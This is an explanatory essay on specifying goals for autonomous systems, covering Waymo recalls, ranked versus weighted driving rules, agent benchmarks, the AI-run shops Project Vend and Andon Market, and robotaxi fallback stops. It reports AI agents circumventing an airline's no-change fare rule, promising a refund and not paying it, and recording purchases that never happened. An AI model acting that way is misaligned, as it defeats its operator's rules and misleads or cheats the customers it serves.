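On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected that the flood might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

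Waymo says the defect is that, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable because of flooding. This looks like bad priorities, and the restriction to faster roads suggests that the competing aim might be to avoid being hit from behind. Stopping in a live lane at 40 mph risks such a collision, so engineers have good reason to make a car less likely to do it. But Waymo doesn't say this is the cause, and perception could still be partly to blame, because the software detected only "potentially" untraversable water. If it misjudged the depth and so gave the danger a low probability, slowing down might have been a sensible response to a bad estimate.

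A planner that adds up costs can also go wrong by compromising. As another illustration that isn't Waymo's design, suppose that a planner chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 40 mph by minimising

$$2v + \frac{(40 - v)^2}{20}$$

where $2v$ is the risk from the water and the other term is the risk of being slower than the traffic behind. Stopping costs 80, and so does carrying on at 40. At 20 mph the cost is only 60, the lowest possible, so the car slows to 20 and drives into the water. The formula assumes that halving the speed halves the danger, which may be fair for a shallow puddle. It is false for water deep enough to float a car, because a car that arrives slowly floats too. Here the designer has put a reasonable weight on the flood but described its danger wrongly.

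We can infer very little about the cause from Waymo's interim remedy, whereas the school bus repair offered a clue. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which shrank the operational design domain. This reduces the danger whether the software misjudges depth or ranks stopping too low. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed.

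### An officer's hand signal

In the fourth recall, 26E087, the software seems not to have remembered a police officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo told The Straits Times that a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, gives the fullest description of the filing, though it is a weaker source than the filing itself. It dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and says the car stopped when the officer waved it to a stop. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

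A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it with the day of the month blacked out. At 10.01 one morning in May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, and moved off once the cross traffic had cleared. A passenger car entered from another street on an officer's signal. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided. The Waymo was going at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. This version doesn't mention an officer telling the Waymo to stop, or anything blocking its view. Someone who read only this report might think the car had never detected the signal.

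Bad priorities are a less likely explanation, because Waymo's software could already give an officer priority over a traffic light. Another crash report on Platform Aeronaut describes a car in Los Angeles in January 2026 that had a green light but began to slow for a uniformed officer directing traffic from the edge of the road. The car in May may therefore have treated the order as lasting only while the officer was in sight. AutoSpies writes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, though this is the site's interpretation. The software might also have kept the order in memory and taken the clearing traffic as a sign that the officer had finished. Or it might have given the order less weight over time, which would make priorities part of the explanation after all.

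Making the car remember the order for longer would not be enough, because a car that holds every order until the same officer cancels it could wait at the junction for hours after the officer has left. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a lorry waits for the lorry to pass, looks again, and eventually moves off if the officer has gone. Engineers have to decide what ends an order: a new signal, the officer's departure, a working traffic light or a certain amount of time. This is a question of value specification as much as memory, because each choice trades the risk of moving too soon against the risk of blocking the road.

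Police also give orders without hand signals. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a manoeuvre that Californian drivers call a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo caught behind one tried to overtake and, Rivers reports, briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan's first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car. The Waymo's software may have failed to recognise the traffic break, or it may have recognised it and given priority to making progress. Neither writer has evidence to show which.

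### Ranked rules instead of weights

Instead of weighting the rules, designers can rank them strictly, so that no gain on a lower-ranked rule can justify violating a higher-ranked one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) develops a general form of this approach. It defines a rule as a function that scores every possible drive by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero meaning no violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of importance.

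To compare two drives $x$ and $y$, write $r(x)$ for how badly $x$ breaks rule $r$. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule $r$ on which $x$ does worse, there is a more important rule $r'$ on which $x$ does better:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In the school bus example, suppose "stay stopped for a school bus" ranks above "don't impede priority vehicles". The planner keeps the car stopped because that does better on the higher-ranked rule, even though it does worse on the lower one. It makes the same choice whether the delay is five seconds or five minutes, and whether the estimated chance of impeding is 0.05 or 0.6, so the change that altered the weighted planner's decision would have no effect here.

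Engineers can leave two rules in a rulebook unranked, for instance because countries differ on which matters more, and rank them later. Until they do, the rulebook may not settle a conflict between those two rules, and the planner needs some other way to choose.

Later work turned these orderings into methods for planning a path. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Xiao and colleagues describe a planner that first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the least important group of rules and tries again, working upwards until it finds a path. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Veer and colleagues convert a ranking into a single reward that standard optimisation software can handle quickly. They give each rule more weight than all the lower rules combined. With three rules that a car either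 keeps or breaks, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict ranking, because breaking the top rule lowers the reward by 4 and breaking both of the others lowers it by only 3.

Steep weights stop working as a strict ranking once probabilities are involved. A 20% chance of breaking the top rule carries an expected penalty of 0.8, which is less than the penalty for certainly breaking the lowest one. The weights of 100 and 50 in the school bus example have the same problem. A designer who wants a strict ranking under uncertainty has to compare the probabilities rule by rule, from the top down. But then, if the software estimates a 0.1% chance that a yellow van is a school bus with its arm out, the car stays behind the van however long the queue grows. In practice the designer needs a tolerance below which the car ignores a risk, and somebody has to choose that number, just as they would choose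 a weight.

### Crossing a solid line for an ambulance

A good ordering also has to break rules when it should. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a robotaxi in a narrow street. Parked cars leave no room at the kerb, and the robotaxi can clear the way only by crossing a solid line into an empty oncoming lane. Most human drivers would cross. Here are two plausible rankings that differ in a single swap:

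| Importance | Lines first | Ambulance first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Avoid collisions | Avoid collisions |
| | Stay inside solid lines | Clear the way for ambulances |
| | Clear the way for ambulances | Stay inside solid lines |
| Lowest | Make progress | Make progress |

Under the lines-first ranking, the robotaxi stays put and blocks the ambulance, even if every sensor is working perfectly. Under the ambulance-first ranking, the method of Xiao and colleagues gives the right result. The planner finds no path that satisfies every rule, so it drops the requirement to make progress. It still finds no path, so it drops the rule against crossing the solid line, and the car crosses. It would not cross into an oncoming lorry, because avoiding collisions ranks higher.

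The ambulance-first ranking fails if the siren is in the next street. Even if the software estimates only a 10% chance that the robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, the car crosses the solid line needlessly, because any chance above zero outranks the line. A weighted planner works better here. If blocking an ambulance carries a penalty of 50 and crossing the line a penalty of 10, the car crosses when the chance of blocking is 90% (an expected penalty of 45 against 10) and stays when it is 10% (5 against 10). A strict ranking with a tolerance of, say, 15% would also keep the car in place, but a new prediction method that raised the estimate from 10% to 20% would send it across the line, much as the 2025 release sent cars past school buses. A strict ranking therefore protects against bad estimates of the less important aims, but not of the more important ones.

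Strict rankings also ignore how much of one thing the car gives up for another. If driving 200 metres in the oncoming lane would save the ambulance one second, the ambulance-first ranking favours it as long as the lane looks clear. Engineers can limit how far the car may go over the line, or write the exception into the rule, as in "stay inside solid lines unless an emergency vehicle needs the space and the other lane is empty". Each exception like this is easy to understand, but people have trouble checking how hundreds of them interact.

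The ranking also depends on what each rule covers. Waymo's "priority vehicles" include public buses and school buses, so a rule that lets the car cross a solid line for any priority vehicle would help an ambulance but would also apply to a city bus that was running late. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus, the car should probably stay, because a child may be crossing on the far side of the bus. If the car can pull onto the shoulder without passing the bus, it can satisfy both rules. The order of priority should therefore be stopping for a school bus, clearing the way for an ambulance, not crossing a solid line, and then letting a city bus through.

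A police officer directing traffic makes this harder, because the officer can overrule most of the list. Hogan asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi along a detour that leads onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car would enter the freeway if its software ranked police directions above everything except avoiding collisions, but it would stay in the junction the officer is trying to clear if the software put the limits of its operational design domain first.

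## Telling an agent what a traveller, a business or a household wants

Engineers can spend months deciding whether a self-driving car should cross a solid line to make way for an ambulance. A customer gives a booking agent much of its specification in a sentence or two, perhaps with a few pages of company rules, and an AI shopkeeper may get little more than a target such as "make a profit". People leave a lot out of these instructions because they expect a human listener to fill in the rest.

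Researchers test how well agents fill in the missing parts of a request with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Travel has several benchmarks, partly because a program can check many of the things that make a trip work.

### Stated wishes and common sense

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent looks up flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay in a closed database of about four million records, then writes a day-by-day plan. Scripts check the plan against up to five kinds of stated requirement: budget, room type, house rules (such as whether pets are allowed), cuisine and means of transport. They also check eight points of common sense that the traveller doesn't mention. For example, each day's activities must be in the city the traveller is in,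 and the plan must include somewhere to sleep.

A plan passes only if it meets every requirement that applies. People wrote at least one valid plan for each request, so every request can be met. But the researchers set the budgets from what those plans cost, which leaves little slack.

At launch, the best agent that had to find its own information used GPT-4-Turbo and passed 0.6% of the time. Some agents repeatedly searched with the wrong date, and others used the same flight number for both directions. Even when given all the information it needed, GPT-4-Turbo passed only 4.4% of the time. It met 80.6% of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. That is close to the 18% one would expect if the eight were independent ($0.806^8 \approx 0.18$).

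Later systems did far better, though scores did not rise steadily over time. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes a method that keeps revising its plans, and *TriFlow* (2025) describes one that retrieves information, makes a plan, and then corrects it in up to eight rounds. *ATLAS* (2025) divides the work among several agents, and *AutoRefine* (2026) reuses skills and rules from earlier attempts.

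| System | Date | Requests | Plans meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, finding its own information | February 2024 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* | January 2025 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| *ATLAS* | September 2025 | 1,000 | 35.0% |
| *TriFlow* | December 2025 | 180 | 91.1% |
| *AutoRefine* | January 2026 | 180 | 80.6% |

The systems use different models and set-ups, so the table isn't a ranking. But the near-perfect score from early 2025 and an earlier result that the same researchers cite show that finding a plan is close to a solved problem when a program can check every requirement. In the earlier result, GPT-4 translated each request into formal constraints and a conventional solver found the plan. That combination passed 97.0% of the test requests.

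Real travellers have requirements that aren't on TravelPlanner's list, and may not share the ones that are. A plan fails if it sends the traveller to the same restaurant twice, but plenty of people on holiday would happily have breakfast at the same café every morning. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the criteria reflect their own consensus.

### Needs the traveller doesn't mention

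In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at these unstated needs. They wrote 800 travel tasks set in an invented but consistent world of 375 cities. In 267 of them, no valid trip exists, and the agent should refuse and give the correct reason. Most tasks involve one or more of 13 types of traveller, such as elderly people, disabled people or families with children. Each type has a fixed list of facilities that the trip must provide, and the agent has to work out that they are needed.

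The best of the 15 agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. The best agent failed mainly at working out needs the traveller hadn't mentioned, which it met in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any. It passed each of the other eight kinds of check at least 86.7% of the time. Weak agents did badly on all nine kinds.

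Longer reasoning didn't clearly help. In the one pair of models that allowed a comparison, the version built for extended reasoning did worse, though the two also differed in other ways. This isn't very surprising, because an agent can't work out personal facts, such as whether someone's grandmother can manage stairs, by reasoning about hotels.

The fixed lists make the scoring exact but limit what the result means. An agent that had the lists would score much better without understanding any individual traveller, and a real disabled traveller may need none of the listed facilities, or something else entirely. Qi and colleagues had a similar problem with a list of 19 pairs of traveller types that supposedly couldn't go together. They dropped it after an audit, partly because several pairs relied on stereotypes about age or disability.

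A human travel agent would ask for clarification, and two other benchmarks include this option. In *Trip+* (2026), an agent must choose at each turn between giving a plan, asking for clarification and reporting that no solution exists. If it chooses wrongly, the scoring stops there, so even a good itinerary earns nothing if the agent should have asked a question first. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) has separate tasks for solving a request alone, drawing out preferences over several turns of conversation, and recognising requests that the agent can't fulfil.

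### An airline agent with a rulebook

An agent that works for an airline has to satisfy the customer and also follow the airline's policy, and the two often conflict. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents handle this. One language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, while the agent talks to the customer, reads the policy and uses software tools to search and change a database. The airline part has 50 tasks, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the retail part has 115 tasks.

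The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. After the conversation, a program compares the database with that state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it misses some breaches of policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit approval. The agent still gets full marks because the database ends up in the right state. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor, also requires the agent to list the details of a change and wait for a "yes" before making it.

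GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks at launch. An airline also needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request properly every time, so the researchers introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ repeated attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the agent tries a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

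$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs are all successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If eight airline customers ask such an agent for the same thing, it will probably make a mistake with at least one of them.

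The same 90% average is much easier to manage if the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its pass^8 is then still 90%, and the airline can identify the kind of request that fails and send it to a member of staff. GPT-4o fell between these two cases. With a 61% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was actually about 25%, so it handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

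Newer scores are higher, but the test has turned out to be faulty. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton HAL, a university project that runs agent benchmarks, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. These include tasks where the answer key contradicts the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. An agent that followed the rules would fail those tasks.

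These faults can hide real differences between models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, corrected the airline section of τ²-Bench and tested its own models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 look equally good on the original tasks, but their scores are ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that raise its scores, although it did submit these corrections to the benchmark's maintainers. The newest leading score is Claude Fable 5's 79.9% in 2026, from *τ²-Bench*, a tracker run by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. That is lower than Opus 4.5's corrected score, but the two probably reflect different task versions and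 set-ups. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host models, and doesn't treat it as a measure of what the models can do.

### Getting round a fare rule

One of the problems Anthropic corrected came from Claude Opus 4.5. Under the test airline's policy, customers can't change a basic economy flight. The benchmark's graders expected the agent to refuse such requests, but Opus 4.5 found two ways to help. In some cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". The policy also allowed customers to upgrade to a higher cabin and to change flights once there, so in other cases Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. It could then move the customer back down.

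Nobody had told the model to look for a way round the rule. Empathy seemed to drive the behaviour, according to Anthropic. One simulated customer needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the case as a sign that the model's abilities "outpace some of the benchmarks". The more technical system card described a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Both descriptions are defensible, and which is better depends on the fare rule's purpose.

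Airlines sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who need flexibility will pay more. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $150 and an economy ticket costs $210. A customer who pays $60 to upgrade, changes the flight and stays in economy has bought a flexible ticket, only later than usual. This looks like good service, since the airline keeps the $60 and a helpful human agent might well have suggested the same thing. But if the customer then moves back to basic economy and gets the $60 back, they have changed an unchangeable ticket for free. That defeats the purpose of the no-change rule, because if every customer could do it, nobody would have a reason to buy the more expensive ticket.

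Cancelling and rebooking is harder to judge. Yao and colleagues illustrate the original τ-bench with a case in which the agent should refuse to change a basic economy flight and offer to cancel and rebook it. A year later, Anthropic counted something very similar as a loophole. The policy may have allowed the customer to cancel in only one of the two cases, but the people who wrote the rules and the answer key evidently found it hard to keep them consistent too.

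The airline could have avoided the argument by stating its aim. When Anthropic added that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model could follow the rule's purpose once it knew it, and Anthropic advises businesses to state the outcome they want to prevent as well as the methods they forbid. But a broad ban would also stop the agent from offering the bereaved customer a full-price upgrade that the airline would have been glad to sell. An agent that notices a permitted route to a forbidden result could instead ask a member of staff. The airline has good reason to want this, since it may be liable for whatever its agent promises.

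### Agents that choose between sellers

A shopping agent has to choose for a buyer who hasn't said how to weigh price against quality, and it may deal with software that represents the seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market for studying this, in which customers' agents and businesses' agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The researchers invent the customers and businesses, so they know what each customer wants and can compare the value customers get from their agents' purchases with what an ideal agent would have achieved. They also look for bias and vulnerability to manipulation.

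An agent might favour whichever offer it reads first. To test for this, researchers can show an agent the same offers many times in random order. If four flights are equally good, each position in the list should get about 25% of the purchases. If the top position gets 60%, the agent is choosing partly by position, and sellers will pay to be listed first. The customer would probably never notice, because each purchase looks reasonable by itself.

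### A shop that had to make a profit

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius's instructions were to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

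Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave away several items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

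Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. An assistant should usually try to please the person it is talking to, but a shopkeeper who does so at every sale will go out of business. The instructions set profit as the goal but left out that customers would push for discounts and how firmly to refuse them.

Helpfulness explains the discounts well, but not all of the losses. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online in the US. Accepting would have been helpful and profitable, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. These mistakes look more like failures of competence than of priorities.

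Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop later became mostly profitable. The company changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. It used newer models, gave Claudius a proper record of customers and orders, and showed it what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic. It still couldn't pay for stock without a person's approval.

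Another change worked less well. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets such as making no sales at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price rather than part of it. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Judged by discounts alone, the problem would have seemed nearly solved. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of the same blind spots. The company concludes that the shop may have made money despite Cash.

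The profit target also did not include obeying the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Customers could still exploit the agent if they tried. Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a later agent from Andon Labs held out better against about 25 journalists at Fortune. The agent refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter from a hotel. But it lost track of orders when dozens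 of requests arrived at once, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

### More pressure for profit, and a real shop

Stating the target more forcefully can produce the opposite problem. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which researchers told several models to maximise their bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. It did so partly at its customers' expense. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, Claude agreed but then didn't pay it.

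Opus 4.6 was a different model from the one that ran the office fridge as Claudius, and its customers were simulated, so the wording of the goal may not explain the difference in behaviour. But neither "generate profits" nor "maximise your balance" specifies how much profit an agent should give up to treat a customer fairly, and Claudius gave up too much while Opus 4.6 gave up too little.

Andon Labs has since tried the same thing with a full-size shop. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026, and its agent, Luna, got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly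 as much as the fees for the AI model alone. It was charging $48 for one book that normally sells for $25.

Many new shops lose money in their first months, so the loss doesn't prove much about Luna's judgement. Its treatment of staff is more revealing, because nobody had told it how to weigh kindness against profit. It was generous with days off and wrote friendly messages to employees who were running late. According to etailment, Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, approves of the friendliness but says more ruthless models made more money in tests.

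Luna eventually moved to dismiss an employee. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna gave repeated warnings before it recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The warnings are hard to reconcile with the 27 unpunished late arrivals, unless the two accounts cover different employees or periods. Either way, the problem was partly memory. A manager that forgets its own rule will be lenient by accident, and employees can't tell whether the leniency is deliberate.

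Andon Labs employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, Lichtenberg reports, rather than relying on Luna's goals to protect them. According to etailment, the company has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. It is often easier to take a decision away from an agent than to describe exactly how the agent should make it.

Warehouse targets can leave out workers in a similar way. If a company scores its robot coordinator on packages per hour, delivering shelves to a workstation faster always counts as an improvement, even if the person lifting the items there hurts their back. To measure this harm, it would be better to count injuries per hour worked than injuries per package, which could fall while the hourly rate rises because each person is handling more packages. It would also be better to follow the same site as its targets change than to compare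 sites with and without robots, which may handle different goods.

### "Tidy the room"

A household robot's goal is even vaguer. A script can check whether a trip fits a budget, but there is no written standard for a tidy living room, and two people in the same house may disagree about what one looks like. If the owner says "tidy the room" and leaves for work, the robot might find socks, a newspaper, a half-built Lego castle and a packet of pills. The owner would be annoyed if the robot left the socks on the floor, and more annoyed if it took the castle apart and put the pieces away.

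The robot could ask about everything, but then the owner might as well do the tidying. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times L > q$$

where $p$ is the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the cost of a wrong guess and $q$ is the cost of the question, including the delay and the annoyance. Here are some invented figures, with costs in minutes of the owner's time and each question costing one minute:

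| Planned action | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put socks in the laundry basket | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | Act |
| Take the Lego castle apart | 30% | 60 | 18 | Ask |
| Recycle the newspaper | 10% | 20 | 2 | Ask |
| Put the newspaper on the table | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Act |

The last two rows show a way to avoid some of the questions. If the robot puts the newspaper on the table, the owner can still throw it away later, so a wrong guess does little harm. An agent that prefers actions people can easily undo needs to ask less often. But if a toddler lives in the house, the designer should make it a fixed rule that the robot moves the pills out of reach, whatever the calculation gives.

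The same reasoning favours asking more questions when booking travel. A hotel without a lift could ruin an expensive trip for someone who can't climb stairs, and asking about it before booking takes a few seconds. In the TREK tests, even the best agent missed unstated needs more than half the time, so $p$ is high as well. An agent that asked one or two questions about who was travelling would probably help more than one that spent longer comparing hotels.

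But the rule works only if the agent can estimate fairly well when it might be wrong. A robot that calculates a 99% chance that the Lego castle is rubbish won't ask about it. Questions also become more irritating as they pile up, and people who get too many may start answering "yes" without reading. An agent can interrupt people less often by asking several questions together or by remembering the answers. A remembered answer may not apply later, though, since the owner who wanted the castle left alone on Monday may want the floor clear for guests on Saturday.

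## When stopping is not the safe choice

A household robot that can't tell whether a Lego castle is rubbish can leave it alone and ask. Engineers give driverless cars a similar default. When a part fails or the software's confidence is too low to continue, the car stops in a state called a minimal risk condition. The SAE definition, which Brettin and colleagues quote, gives the purpose as reducing "the risk of a crash". That purpose doesn't include keeping the road clear for emergency vehicles, so a stopped car can meet the definition while blocking an ambulance.

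The argument for stopping assumes that a car that moves less is less likely to hit something, that other people can adapt to a stationary car, and that help will arrive before the delay does much harm. Tandon and colleagues identify the first two assumptions and imply the third when they describe a car with failing sensors that stops and waits until the problem is resolved. All three are reasonable on a quiet street with an empty kerb.

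### Traffic behind a stopped car

A car that stops to avoid something ahead can still be hit from behind. In an earlier study, some members of Brettin and colleagues' team simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe.

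A rough calculation shows why. If both vehicles travel at speed $v$ and can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least

$$d = v \times t$$

where $t$ is the driver's reaction time. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 20 metres. A driver one second behind has only 13 metres and hits the car. If the car brakes gently instead, at 3 metres per second squared, and the follower can brake at 8, a gap of between 5 and 6 metres is enough. But the gentle stop carries the car 30 metres down the road instead of 11, which is dangerous if the software can't tell what is ahead. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that a car has to analyse its surroundings before a stop can count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

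### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then set off again with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise released:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
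|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually stops the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

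The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, because it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the type of collision, and it misclassified this one. According to Koopman, one of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't track them.

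The recall filing suggests that the car had already stopped, and that it made things worse by moving to get out of traffic. Tandon and colleagues give nearly the opposite account, in which a sudden stop caused more harm. Cruise's repair would have kept the car stationary. The collision is therefore evidence that less motion means less risk, and evidence against treating the kerb as safer than wherever the car happens to be. Staying still would not have ended the emergency, though. When the car finally stopped, a tyre was on at least one of her legs, and people had to work out how to free her.

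Help was available almost at once, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved. Koopman argues that it should have needed approval from remote staff first. Waiting a few more seconds for them would have had little effect on the surrounding traffic.

Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week in February 2026. A fleet that drove that much with the same fault as Cruise's software would have between two and 21 such collisions a year.

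### Ambulances and fire engines

The assumption that other people can adapt to a stopped car failed in Austin on 1 March 2026. A gunman had shot people outside a bar on West Sixth Street, and the first emergency call came at 1.58 a.m. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance service commander told a city council hearing that about eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. The ambulance had to take another route.

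A police officer got into the car and drove it to a nearby garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that he did so within a minute and a half of arriving, while Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that police said it took a few minutes. The two times may have different starting points. Officials said this blockage did not significantly affect patient care.

A second blockage drew less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymo cars stood in a line at a junction on it while ambulances queued behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, as the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance. In the Chronicle's account, the officials' reassurance about patient care covered the car on Nueces Street but not this queue.

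Tandon and colleagues treat the Nueces Street case as a fallback stop, but that may be wrong. Waymo said the car was on its way to pick up a passenger, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), and bystander video shows it inching forward. The car may have been unable to determine how to proceed, or it may have been trying to continue its trip on a street full of emergency vehicles. Outsiders can't tell which because Waymo's account to officials is confidential, but the car blocked the ambulance in either case.

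A stopped car can also block work already under way. An Austin fire chief told the same hearing that a Waymo car entered a fire scene in the city in October 2025 and backed over a hose. Once the hose filled with water, the car was stuck there.

Much smaller machines can cause similar trouble. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that in September 2025 someone filmed a Serve Robotics delivery robot blocking a Los Angeles fire engine on an emergency call in Hollywood. Tandon and colleagues write that the robot hesitated while crossing the road and delayed the firefighters, but they don't say by how long. A robot halfway across a road should usually finish crossing or turn back rather than stop.

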